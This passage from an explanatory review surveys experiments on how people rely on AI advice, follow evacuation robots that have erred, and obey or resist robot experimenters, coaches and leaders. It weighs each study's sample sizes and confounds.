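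People who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24, and those who had seen five bid 21. When the reward is 50 cents, a tool that works nine times in ten is worth 45 cents and one that works half the time is worth 25, so bids fell by only six cents while the tool's value fell by 20. Lee and See would call this poor resolution, because trust hardly changed when the machine's performance did. Some caution about the better tool was reasonable, though, since participants had to write the instructions themselves and might have doubted they could do it well.

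Anthis and colleagues also varied which diagrams the tool got wrong. AI systems often fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard, and the researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Failures on simple diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more.

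### Explanations and thinking first

A remedy for over-reliance may make people better at spotting wrong advice, or it may only make them more reluctant to take any advice, so that they also miss right answers. The evidence on remedies is discouraging overall. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and counted seven in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which it worsened it, and six with no clear effect.

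Explanations let users check an AI's reasoning, but they may not expose a wrong answer. Bansal and colleagues, who used the law-school questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, so people got no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Highlighting did slightly better in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave short justifications for its wrong answers too, and people followed most of those answers. An explanation helps only if the user can see what is wrong with it, and fluent writing may hide the fault.

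In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think before they accepted an AI's answer. One showed the AI's suggestion only on request, another made people decide for themselves first, and the third made them wait for the suggestion. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary AI explanations alone.

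That does not show that people got better at telling good advice from bad, since people who have committed to a first answer may also stick to it when the advice is good, as Schoeffer and colleagues warned. The designs also had a practical drawback, because people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced over-reliance most. On average, the designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, and the first group may have needed the help less.

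### Warnings, second crew members and money

Skitka reports a second cockpit experiment, with 144 students. She told some of them in training that they must check every instruction, added the word "Verify" to the aid's messages for some, and had some work in pairs. None of these measures reduced errors of either kind.

Students whose training described errors of omission and commission, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for students who received ordinary training. The description of these errors did not help students notice events that the aid had missed, probably because a missed event, unlike a wrong instruction, gives people nothing to check. The results do not show whether these students had become better at spotting wrong instructions or had started to ignore the aid's correct instructions too.

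In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, paying people for accuracy, with a reminder at every question, cut requests for the AI's answer from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised correct answers from 11 to 16 per cent. But here too, anything that made people use the AI less would have improved their scores, because it was nearly always wrong. If the AI had been nearly always right, the same change would have counted as under-reliance.

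Shaw and Nave's third experiment can tell the two apart, because their chatbot was sometimes right. Of 450 participants, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it. Among people who consulted the chatbot, the results were:

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed its right answers | 88% | 92% |
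| Rejected its wrong answers | 20% | 42% |

Both rates rose, so people had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is the clearest such improvement among these remedies, though people still followed more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it is unclear which caused the improvement. Participants also solved more puzzles without any AI, 64 per cent compared with 42, which suggests that they caught more of the chatbot's mistakes because they were working harder on the puzzles.

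### Systems that withhold advice

If the machine could detect when it was likely to be wrong, it could withhold advice in those cases, which developers call abstention. People would then have fewer bad answers to accept and less need to tell good advice from bad, but abstention could also change how they treat the advice they still receive.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this second effect with a series of personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice on every decision. The other used a system that withheld advice on some decisions, and participants knew that it advised selectively. The researchers chose at random when to withhold advice and kept its quality the same for both groups.

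People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when the system was selective, while those who did not tended to accept less. The researchers attribute the first result to selective advice reducing the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's view with one's own. The self-described experts accepted less of the constant advice as the decisions went on, even though it was always sound. Their acceptance declined more slowly when the system sometimes abstained.

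Accepting more advice was beneficial in this experiment because the advice was never wrong. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether abstention makes people better at rejecting mistakes. Exploratory results suggest that the knowledgeable group took more advice where it would have improved their decisions, which would reduce under-reliance. If a real system abstained in the wrong cases and gave bad advice in others, making people more willing to accept its advice could do harm.

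Users also have to know when the system is abstaining, because a blank screen can mean either that it found nothing or that it abstained. Skitka's students and the British mammogram readers erred most clearly when the machine gave no warning.

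## Experiments on trusting robots that make mistakes

People in those experiments mostly had no warning that the machine was about to fail. Robotics researchers have also studied whether people follow a robot after watching it make a mistake. Engineers at Georgia Tech ran the best-known experiment of this kind and reported it in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016).

### A guide robot and a fire alarm

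The engineers recruited 42 people, most of them students. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the engineers told the volunteers to follow a robot to a conference room, where they would read an article and take a test on it. The engineers did not mention an emergency. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had an unlit sign on its side that read "Emergency Guide Robot".

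The main experiment in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) had 26 participants. For half of them, the robot went straight to the conference room, and for the other half, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Once each participant was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Participants who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit, with its white arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in by a different door, which had exit signs.

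Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reports that 30 people started the experiment, but two never left the conference room and the researchers removed another two. The other 26 all followed the robot.

Because everybody followed the robot, the experiment can't show how much its earlier mistakes mattered. Even if a quarter of all people would refuse to follow a robot that had got lost, a sample of 13 could, by chance, contain none of them. The main experiment also doesn't clearly show over-reliance, because the robot, despite its poor record, was pointing to a real exit. Evacuation robots are supposed to send people to exits they would not have chosen, because crowds tend to leave by the door they came in and get stuck there.

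The other 16 people took part in smaller exploratory tests. For several, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and a researcher said it had broken down. Wagner, in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, lists five people who met an immobilised robot and six who received incorrect guidance. The incorrect guidance is the better test of over-reliance, because the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture in the way and no visible exit. Most people in this test did not go back the way they had come.

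Not all of them headed for the dark room. Paul Robinette, who led the study, said in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) that of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left by the marked exit. So 11 of the 16 people in the exploratory tests followed it. The researchers found that only errors during the emergency itself put people off following the robot.

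### Why people abandoned a simulated robot

The result surprised the researchers because people in their online simulations had often abandoned a robot after one failure. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes two of these simulations. Participants had to find their way out of a virtual office building twice and chose each time whether to use a guide robot. In the first round, the robot led them straight to the exit, took a long detour, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight.

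In one experiment, participants could earn a $1 bonus in each round, which shrank to nothing if they took 90 seconds. In the other, the screen announced an emergency and they "survived" only if they got out within 60 seconds. Among people who had used the robot in the first round, the share who chose it again was:

| | After the robot succeeded | After the robot failed |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus experiment | 83% | 70% |
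| Emergency experiment | 97% | 52% |

In the emergency experiment, 29 people abandoned a robot that had failed, and 25 of them said they did so because it had performed badly. It made no difference whether the robot had taken a detour or never reached the exit. In the bonus experiment, only 40 per cent of people said they trusted the robot after it failed, but 70 per cent used it again, so measuring trust alone would have underestimated how many would follow it. Some used it again out of curiosity, and others because they thought poor help was better than none.

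One likely reason for the different result at Georgia Tech is that the simulated robot failed at the same task it was about to repeat, and people lost a bonus or a virtual life as a result. The real robot only wasted a little time on the way to a meeting room. The evacuees may have thought that a robot that navigated poorly could still have reliable information about fire exits, which would be an example of what Lee and See call specificity. People online also had to answer a direct question about whether they wanted the robot, which prompted them to think about its record, whereas the evacuees opened a door and found the robot already pointing.

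Repeated experience with a robot strongly affects how much people trust it. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) asked 110 people to imagine spending four weeks on safari while a robot fed their cat. Each day they chose between going on a trip and checking on the cat. As the robot kept working, people trusted it more and checked less. The robot then failed for three days in a row in the last week. Reports from other users and a demonstration of the robot's skills had little lasting effect.

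### Authority, time pressure and politeness

The Georgia Tech researchers suggested that people came to see the robot as an authority figure and were more likely to trust it under the time pressure of an emergency. Some participants did mention its sign as a reason for following it. Time pressure alone is a weaker explanation, because the online participants saw a countdown clock and about half still abandoned a robot that had failed. Smoke and a real alarm may create a different kind of pressure from an on-screen clock.

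Ullrich and colleagues suggest that danger may increase over-trust, partly because people can share responsibility for a bad outcome with the robot. But imagined danger seems to have made people less willing to use the robot. Before seeing it perform, 85 per cent of participants in the bonus experiment chose to use it, compared with 70 per cent in the emergency experiment, where many said they didn't want to put their lives in the hands of a machine.

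Other explanations make the result less alarming. The researchers acknowledged that participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment. Young students may also trust technology more than other people do. Wagner reports that participants gave the emergency low scores for realism, which suggests that many felt safe. Because few participants noticed the exit sign, many may never have weighed the robot's directions against it. The researchers had also told them at the start to follow this robot, and nobody had told them to stop.

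Feeling safe can't be the whole explanation, because many of the online participants rejected the robot even though they were presumably safe at home. But it is easier to reject a robot by clicking a button than by walking past it in a researcher's study. In experiments on obedience to robot experimenters, people may likewise be obeying the researchers rather than the robot.

One way to avoid this problem is to study people who don't know they are in an experiment. Wagner describes a 2017 study by Serena Booth and colleagues, in which a robot tried to get students who had recently received a security warning to let it through a secure door. When the robot had an excuse for entering, 80 per cent opened the door. Fifteen people said afterwards that they had considered whether it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. The students could not have been reassured by knowing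 it was an experiment, but they may well have opened the door out of politeness, and doing a robot a favour doesn't require confidence in its judgment.

### Robots against crowds

The Georgia Tech participants saw nobody else leaving the building when they opened the door, but in a real fire there would be other people, who might be going the other way. Nayyar and Wagner, in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, tested this situation at Penn State University using an online simulation with 480 participants. A robot guided them to a meeting room, either directly or after a pointless figure of eight around an office. Then an emergency began, with a 40-second countdown. The robot directed everyone to the right, and for half of the participants a crowd ran to the left. Both exits were out of sight and equally far away.

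Some participants had a robot that led them all the way to the exit. Others had a series of stationary robots, each pointing towards the next. The share who followed was:

| | No crowd | Crowd going the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Leading robot, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Leading robot, earlier mistake | 60% | 12% |
| Pointing robots, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Pointing robots, earlier mistake | 19% | 3% |

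A leading robot that had made a mistake lost 15 percentage points when there was no crowd, a difference that could be due to chance, and 33 points when there was one. A mistake may therefore matter most when people can see another way out. The Georgia Tech participants could have used the marked exit, but few noticed it.

The figures for pointing robots are hard to reconcile with the Georgia Tech result. Georgia Tech's physical robot also pointed with its arms, and everyone in the main experiment followed it. Either a physical robot is far more persuasive than one on a screen, or the Georgia Tech participants were responding to something other than the robot, such as the researchers' earlier instruction to follow it.

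More experiments with physical robots would help settle this, but few exist. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) found only one from outside his own research, in which about 12 per cent of evacuees followed the robot. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues filmed 14 people in a physical evacuation for *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), mainly to build a model that predicts how evacuees move.

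### Explanations and apologies

Designers can try to win back followers by having the robot explain itself. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, repeated the simulation with a crowd and a leading robot that had made a mistake. This time the robot displayed a message that asked people to follow it, in most cases with a reason:

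| Message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None (from the earlier experiment) | 12% |
| A request with no reason | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Only the last two messages did clearly better than no message. The emergency message's result gives some support to the idea that people defer to a robot's official role, though it did not do clearly better than "because I am a robot". The most successful message gave people a relevant reason to follow the robot, but they could not check it, and it was misleading because the two exits were equally far away. In a second experiment, a longer explanation persuaded no more people than a short one and added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

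In other simulations that Wagner describes, a robot could regain people's trust by apologizing or promising to do better when they were choosing an exit, but not straight after its mistake. People regained trust even though the robot's words were no evidence that it had improved. Apologies and promises may stop working if a robot keeps failing. Safety+Health's *'Three strikes'* reports a University of Michigan study in which 240 people worked alongside a robot that made repeated mistakes. After three mistakes, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored their trust.

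### Odd requests and a disputed medication time

In the bonus experiment, people's opinion of the robot fell much further than their use of it, and a similar gap appears in a study of household robots. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had people interact with a home companion robot that worked either correctly or faultily and then made unusual requests. The faults significantly changed how participants perceived the robot, but Robinette and colleagues note that people carried out the requests despite its errors. They suggest that their own online participants reacted more strongly because they were trying to survive a simulated emergency, though they acknowledge that Salem's team used a real robot. Salem's participants may also have assumed that the researchers had a reason for the requests.

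Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, studied a disagreement with more serious consequences. They showed 176 people a video, filmed from the user's point of view, in which a healthcare robot serves a whole family. The robot announces that it is 4 pm and time for the user's medication, but the user remembers it being due at 5 pm. When asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 participants chose the robot's time, 53 chose the remembered time, and ten gave a different answer.

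In one version, the robot only stated the time. In another, it also gave details from its records, including that somebody had used an iPad and the family's shared account. This explanation changed whom people blamed for the discrepancy. The share who blamed the user, for example for misremembering, fell from half to 22 per cent, while the share who thought someone else had altered the information rose from 5 to 35 per cent. But the explanation made no clear difference to which time people chose.

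People's choices did vary with their own theory of what had gone wrong:

| Most likely cause, in the participant's view | Chose the robot's time |
|---|---|
| The user | 87% |
| The clocks had changed | 63% |
| The robot | 46% |
| Somebody else had altered the information | 34% |

Wang and colleagues interpret these results as showing a tendency to over-trust the robot, especially because nearly half of those who blamed it still followed it, which is worrying when the decision is about medication. But the participants had no memory of their own to rely on, only what a character in a video said, and the study never established which time was right. Many participants also took the possibility of error into account, since those who suspected a fault or interference were much less likely to follow the robot. The researchers acknowledge that people might behave differently with a real robot at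 home.

### An expressive robot that breaks the rules of conversation

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) found that a robot's physical presence is not always enough to make people overlook its mistakes. Their experiment, reported in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* in *Science Robotics*, involved 50 men who each spent about two and a half hours in a laboratory with Pepper, a humanoid robot. A hidden operator controlled Pepper from a script, according to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*. Half the men met an expressive Pepper, which made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening. The other half met one that spoke the same lines but stayed still.

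Each man had three sessions with the robot. Each session began with small talk, followed by two tasks. In the first task, he imagined being stranded on a desert island and picked the most useful of three items. The robot then argued for one he had not chosen. In the second, he ranked five paintings, heard the robot's critique and could change his ranking. The robot behaved sensibly in the first two sessions. In the third session, it interrupted him, made irrelevant remarks, asked him to repeat himself and gave illogical reasons for its choices.

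The researchers asked the men how much they trusted the robot and counted how often they changed a decision to match its suggestion. They also measured activity at the front of the brain with light sensors worn on the head and tested saliva for oxytocin, a hormone often associated with bonding. Once the robot began making errors, its influence on decisions fell by more than half. Reported trust fell sharply with both versions, but people acted on that loss of trust only with the expressive robot. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* adds that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot.

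Errors by the expressive robot also increased activity in brain regions that people use to reason about other minds. Higher oxytocin was associated with lower trust, so the researchers think the hormone may act as a warning signal here. Fortune (2026) argues that expressive behaviour makes people see a mistake as a social offence instead of a technical fault. But the proposed chain from brain activity to oxytocin, trust and behaviour comes from exploratory analyses of a small, all-male group. The errors also came in the last session, when the men may have been tired or bored. Further analyses that varied the order gave the pattern only weak support.

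A friendly manner can sometimes preserve trust in a robot that makes errors. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, had 80 students search for coded cubes with a robotic dog. When the dog was bad at finding useful cubes but followed them around and danced at their successes, students reported about as much trust in it as in a competent dog. When it was bad at the task and ignored them, they reported substantially less trust. This experiment measured reported trust, while Topoglu and colleagues also measured behavior. The kind of error may matter too. The dog stayed attentive while it failed at the search, but Pepper's interruptions were a failure of attention, which may be especially jarring from a robot that has been nodding along.

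The Pepper result is compatible with the evacuation study because the two robots made different kinds of errors. Pepper gave bad reasons for the choice it was recommending, so a man who ignored its illogical argument about a survival item was right to do so, whether or not he trusted the robot. The Georgia Tech robot made its mistakes earlier, on another task, and its directions looked plausible when the alarm sounded. Some people did stop following it when it pointed to a dark room instead. The evacuees also had little time and no obvious plan of their own, whereas the men with Pepper had already made a choice and could keep it.

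## Experiments on taking orders from robots

Researchers who study obedience to robots have the robots order people to do things they want to refuse, unlike the Georgia Tech robot, which pointed to an exit, or Pepper, which argued for a survival item. Most of their experiments follow the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who in the early 1960s had a man in a lab coat tell volunteers to give a stranger stronger and stronger electric shocks, which the volunteers did not know were fake. When they hesitated, the man used a fixed series of increasingly firm prompts, and many volunteers continued to the strongest shock. Robotics researchers have kept the prompts but mostly replaced the shocks with boring work.

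### Renaming files

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues at the University of Manitoba had people change file extensions from "jpg" to "png" by hand. The batches grew from 10 files to 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, and participants did not know how many there would be. Anyone who seemed reluctant to continue heard a scripted prompt modelled on Milgram's. The researchers counted people as obedient if they kept going until the session ended at 80 minutes.

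The orders came either from a 27-year-old man or from Nao, a small, child-like robot. A hidden operator controlled the robot's speech and gestures, according to UM Today's *Aye, robot* (2014). The researchers told participants that they were helping the engineering department test a highly advanced robot. This explained why a robot was running the session, but it also meant that people may have stayed to help the engineers rather than because of the robot's authority.

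The Manitoba group then tried other machines. Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young, in *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*, used a disc-shaped Roomba and a computer server fitted with lights and sounds as well as the humanoid. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, compared the results with those for the human experimenter. The group sizes below are the ones the percentages imply:

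| Experimenter | Obeyed | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 86% | 12 of 14 |
| Small humanoid robot | 46% | 6 of 13 |
| Disc-shaped robot | 38% | 3 of 8 |
| Computer server | 50% | 4 of 8 |

The gap between the man and the humanoid is just large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. People also complained more crudely in front of the humanoid than the man, sometimes with expletives, according to Vice's *a robot made me do it*. The differences between the robots mean very little, because one more obedient person would have given the disc the same obedience rate as the server. With only eight people, a result of 38 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 9 to 76 per cent. Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no effect of the robot's form, or of whether it seemed to act on its own, but they could easily have missed one with groups this small. The figures for the man and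 the humanoid also match those from 2013, so the researchers apparently did not assign people to all four experimenters at random.

An early report on the research, *Placing robots in positions of authority* (2013), concludes only that people were less obedient to "our particular robot" than to a human. The finding is also limited to one particular human, since everyone in that group took orders from the same man.

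Young and Cormier (2014), in *Can robots be managers, too?*, suggested that robots might eventually take over some of managers' simpler tasks. A later experiment at SWPS University in Poland gives a reason to doubt this. Researchers repeated the file-renaming task with the robot Pepper and a human experimenter, who gave prompts when participants seemed reluctant, for example when they paused for more than ten seconds. The robot got 63 per cent of people to obey, and the human got 75 per cent. A study would need over 200 people in each group to detect a gap of that size reliably.

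The difference in output was more striking. People supervised by the human renamed 355 files on average, while those supervised by the robot renamed 224. The average time per file was 23 seconds under the human and 82 seconds under the robot. The 82-second average can't describe a typical person, because renaming 224 files at that rate would take five hours. A few very slow participants probably pulled it up. Even so, people can obey a robot's instruction to stay at their desks without doing much work, and measuring only obedience would miss this.

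### Electric shocks

Tomasz Grzyb, Konrad Maj and Dariusz Doliński, also at SWPS University, used Milgram's original task in 2023. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, participants played a teacher who had to shock a student for each mistake. The student was an actor and received no shocks. A robot gave the orders to 20 people and a professor gave them to another 20. In each group, 18 people (90 per cent) pressed all ten buttons. The two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth.

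Ethical rules limited the supposed shocks to 150 volts, a third of the maximum on Milgram's machine, so nobody had to decide whether to go further. It is also hard to show that one authority is stronger than another when nearly everyone obeys. With 20 people in each group, the true rates could differ by almost 20 percentage points without the difference showing up. The result is good evidence that people will follow a robot's order to hurt somebody, at least in a university laboratory, but weak evidence that a robot has as much authority as a professor.

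### Extra practice

*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring et al., 2021) reports experiments in which a robot had much less influence than a person. Participants practised spotting hostile vehicles in blurry radar images before what they thought would be a test. The researchers told them to practise until they felt ready, and introduced a coach called Alex, who was either a woman or a robot. After every 25 images, the screen showed an invented score slightly above the pass mark.

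When participants asked to move on to the test, the coach urged them to keep practising. The four prompts began with a polite request and ended by calling more practice "absolutely essential". The session ended when a participant asked for the fifth time, and there was no test. The researchers measured how long people continued between their first request and their fifth. They ran the experiment with 60 civilians and then with 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy:

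| Coach | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 21.5 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Nao | 9.6 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Modified Roomba | 9.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Baxter, a humanoid about six feet tall | Not used | 7.8 minutes |

A bigger robot did not command more obedience, and cadets were no more obedient than civilians. The researchers had thought that size might matter and that cadets might be more obedient because they live under a chain of command. Half the civilians saw the coach on a live video link instead of in the room, and they continued for only slightly less time.

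Only two of the 40 civilians with a robot coach refused from the start, and participants identified vehicles about as accurately for a robot as for a woman. But no group got the same prompts as plain text on a screen, so it is unclear how much of the extra practice was due to the robot rather than to being told that more practice was needed. The researchers also excluded seven civilians who had not finished within the hour. Some of them may have been the most obedient, in which case the civilian averages are too low.

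### Why obedience varied

Haring and colleagues' results are closer to Manitoba's than they look. In Manitoba, people continued to the end about half as often with the small humanoid as with the man. With Haring and colleagues' robots, people practised for 28 to 45 per cent as long as they did with the women. The exception is the shock experiment, where the robot did as well as the professor.

The length of the task may explain part of this. Pressing ten buttons takes little time, and each press is only slightly worse than the last. Renaming files for 80 minutes gives people far more chances to quit, so a difference between a strong authority and a weak one has more time to appear.

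The experiments also differed in what stopping meant. Someone who stopped renaming files or giving shocks was quitting the experiment, while Haring and colleagues' participants were only moving on to the next stage, as the researchers had told them to do when they felt ready. They had a score that showed they would pass and a button marked "Advance to Testing", so the coach was contradicting both the researchers and the score. Several participants complained afterwards that the coach's feedback had not helped them learn, which may have given them another reason to ignore it.

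The rules for prompting differed too. Haring and colleagues' coaches prompted people only when they asked to move on, and had only four prompts, so a participant could finish by asking five times in a row. In the Polish file-renaming experiment, a pause of just over ten seconds could trigger a prompt, so people could hear from the robot before they had decided to stop.

Part of the human's advantage may come from being in the room, because it is embarrassing to refuse someone in person. In a 2019 experiment by Schneeberger and colleagues, an animated character or a person on a video call told people to do up to 18 stressful or embarrassing things, such as galloping like a horse. About 45 per cent of each group did all 18. The person may have been obeyed no more than the character because both were on a screen. However, the small effect of video in Haring and colleagues' experiment suggests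 that physical presence is not the main reason. These explanations remain guesses, because no experiment has kept the robot the same and varied the task, the prompts and the meaning of stopping one at a time.

### Borrowed authority

In most of these experiments, participants had reason to think that a human was behind the robot's orders. Chang, Rea and colleagues point out in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* that a researcher first has to introduce the robot as an experimenter or a coach, so its authority comes from the researcher. The Manitoba team noticed that participants sometimes treated a person, not the robot, as the one in charge. Vice reports that some also realised somebody was controlling the robot from another room. Someone who renames files for 80 minutes on a robot's orders may therefore be obeying the university rather than the robot.

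Comparing the robot with a human experimenter partly solves this problem, because the man in Manitoba had the same university behind him. 86 per cent of people obeyed him and 46 per cent obeyed the robot, which shows that people gave less weight to the university's orders when they came through a robot. The comparison does not show how many would have obeyed a robot with no institution behind it.

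Robots that people meet in public places often lack that backing, and the results are mixed. Chang and colleagues cite a robot that people ignored when it asked them to keep a safe distance from one another, and cases in which children abused robots that made requests of them. Another robot patrolled near some food to discourage people from taking it. This had some effect, but less than a person sitting there quietly.

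In a 2018 experiment by Agrawal and Williams, a guard robot stood at the exit of a building, spoke in a low, dominating voice and spread its arms to send people to another door. About 60 per cent complied, although nobody had told them that the robot had any authority. But using another door is a small inconvenience, and walking around a large machine with its arms out may seem like more trouble, so people could have complied without thinking that the robot had any right to direct them.

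Chang and colleagues' own experiment separated compliance from perceived authority more clearly. They showed 942 people videos of Pepper making requests and counted how many requests each person would follow. In one version, Pepper behaved in ways meant to suggest unusual ability or a human operator, such as holding an open-ended conversation and identifying what people were doing without looking at them. People complied with more requests in this version, but they rated the robot as having less authority. They were watching videos online, so they gave up little by complying.

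According to Vice, 76 per cent of the people who took orders from the robot in the Manitoba experiment considered it a legitimate authority, but only 46 per cent obeyed it to the end. Some people evidently accepted that the robot was entitled to run the session and still stopped renaming files. Other people obey a robot without believing it has the right to command them, so obedience can't be used to measure that belief.

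People may even obey an order while openly doubting it. In *What If It Is Wrong*, Karli, Cao and Huang studied robots that supervised people after making an error. They illustrate their study with a user who asks whether the robot might be wrong, double-checks the recipe, and then adds the wrong ingredient anyway, so a record of the user's actions would show compliance but not the doubt.

### Robots in charge

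Putting a robot in charge made it less influential in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2021), the opposite of what we would expect if robots had authority of their own. The researchers distinguished formal authority, which comes from a role, from real authority, which comes from controlling rewards and penalties. The University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* gives bosses, teachers and parents as examples of people with formal authority.

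Thirty-two people did memory tasks and puzzles with the robot Pepper. Pepper ran the session for half of them, with no human in the room. Shane Saunderson ran it for the other half and introduced Pepper as a helper. In both conditions, participants answered a question, heard Pepper's suggestion and answered again, as in the judge-advisor design. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that Pepper's persuasion rate as a helper was around 60 per cent with both men and women. When Pepper was in charge, the rate was around 45 per cent with women and 25 per cent with men.

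Saunderson thinks the robot in charge lacked legitimacy because people felt they had little in common with it and had no history of trusting it. He also suggests, more speculatively, that men felt threatened by a robot above them. The figures for men and women come from only part of each group of 16, so the difference between the sexes needs a larger study. A simpler explanation for the main result is that participants may have distrusted the arrangement more than they objected to a robot having authority. The helper robot came with a human who vouched for it, while participants in the other condition walked into a room and found only a robot. Saunderson watched most of them look around uncomfortably for up to two minutes.

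All the participants finished the session, including those supervised only by Pepper. They came in when the robot told them to, sat down and did its puzzles. They let it run the experiment even though they were less willing to believe its answers. Employees might similarly follow a robot manager's instructions but ignore its advice.

People may object more strongly when a robot punishes them. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) describes research by Jois and Wagner, who found that people were less likely to comply with punishments administered by a robot and might not accept its authority to punish. Punishment tests authority more than most orders do, because people have little reason to accept a penalty they could avoid unless they think whoever imposes it has the right to. By contrast, someone may rename files out of politeness or because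 it is easier than arguing.

The way a robot gives an order also seems to matter. In an online study by Babel (2024), 335 people imagined meeting a delivery robot at a lift too small for both of them. They were less accepting of a robot that commanded them to let it go first than of one that asked.

Not every experiment shows resistance to robots with authority. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* also describes an experiment in which people worked with both a human and a robot and were influenced more by whichever had authority. It mentions another in which people were more likely to comply with a robot they thought had more authority than the experimenter.

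### Legitimate and illegitimate robot leaders

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?*, argue that these results conflict because researchers gave robots power without checking whether people accepted it. They define power as control over resources and legitimacy as people's psychological acceptance of that power, which is close to what other researchers call perceived legitimacy. In their view, power increases compliance only when people think the leader ought to have it.

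The three experiments had a total of 431 participants and were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plans in advance. Participants worked online with a robot on an allocation task under uncertainty. The leader made the final decision and controlled the bonuses. Participants answered on a continuous scale, so they could partly go along with the leader instead of having to obey or refuse.

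In the first two experiments, Cao and colleagues put either a robot or a human in power. They gave a reason that made the arrangement seem legitimate or illegitimate, or gave no reason. The grounds for legitimacy were competence (being good at the task) and procedural fairness (getting the position through a fair process). People complied more with a robot whose power seemed legitimate than with one whose power seemed illegitimate.

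Money alone can't explain the difference, because the illegitimate robot controlled bonuses too. Of the two grounds for legitimacy, competence is weaker evidence about authority, because people who learn that a robot is competent have reason to think its answers are right and may follow it as they would a good decision aid. A fair appointment gives them much less reason to think so, so the effect of procedural fairness is better evidence that people respond to a leader's right to decide as well as to its skill.

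In the third experiment, the researchers compared a robot leader with a human one without telling participants whether the leader's power was justified. Participants rated the robot as less legitimate and complied with it less, and the lower legitimacy statistically accounted for the lower compliance. This suggests why robots might start at a disadvantage even when nobody has given people a reason to reject them.

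This experiment is weaker evidence of cause than the first two, because the researchers measured legitimacy instead of varying it. Somebody who dislikes a robot may refuse to follow it and also call its power illegitimate, without either reaction causing the other. People who have just followed a leader may also justify doing so by calling the leader legitimate.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The robot was virtual, the collaboration was simulated and the task was narrow. Their attempts to make power seem legitimate or illegitimate were also fairly weak, which may be why people's attitudes changed less than their compliance did. If the participants were spread evenly, each combination of leader and reason in the first two experiments had only about 24 people, too few to detect small differences.

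The theory explains several earlier results, though only in hindsight. Saunderson and Nejat's participants got no explanation of why Pepper was in charge. A researcher endorsed Haring and colleagues' coaches, but some people found the coaches' feedback useless, which would undermine a claim to competence. Manitoba's robot fits the theory less well, since most people considered it legitimate but fewer than half obeyed it to the end. Legitimacy may be enough to shift an answer on a scale without being enough to keep someone renaming files for 80 minutes.

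## How people rate the fairness of machine judges and officials

Cao and colleagues could put a robot in charge of a small bonus and study people's reactions, but it would be unethical to let a machine send people to prison for a study. Most research on machine judges and officials therefore uses vignette experiments. Participants are randomly assigned to read a short description of a case decided by either a human or an algorithm, with the rest of the text kept as similar as possible. They then rate the decision, often from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). If the two groups' average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the change of decision-maker.

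### Tasks that seem to need a human

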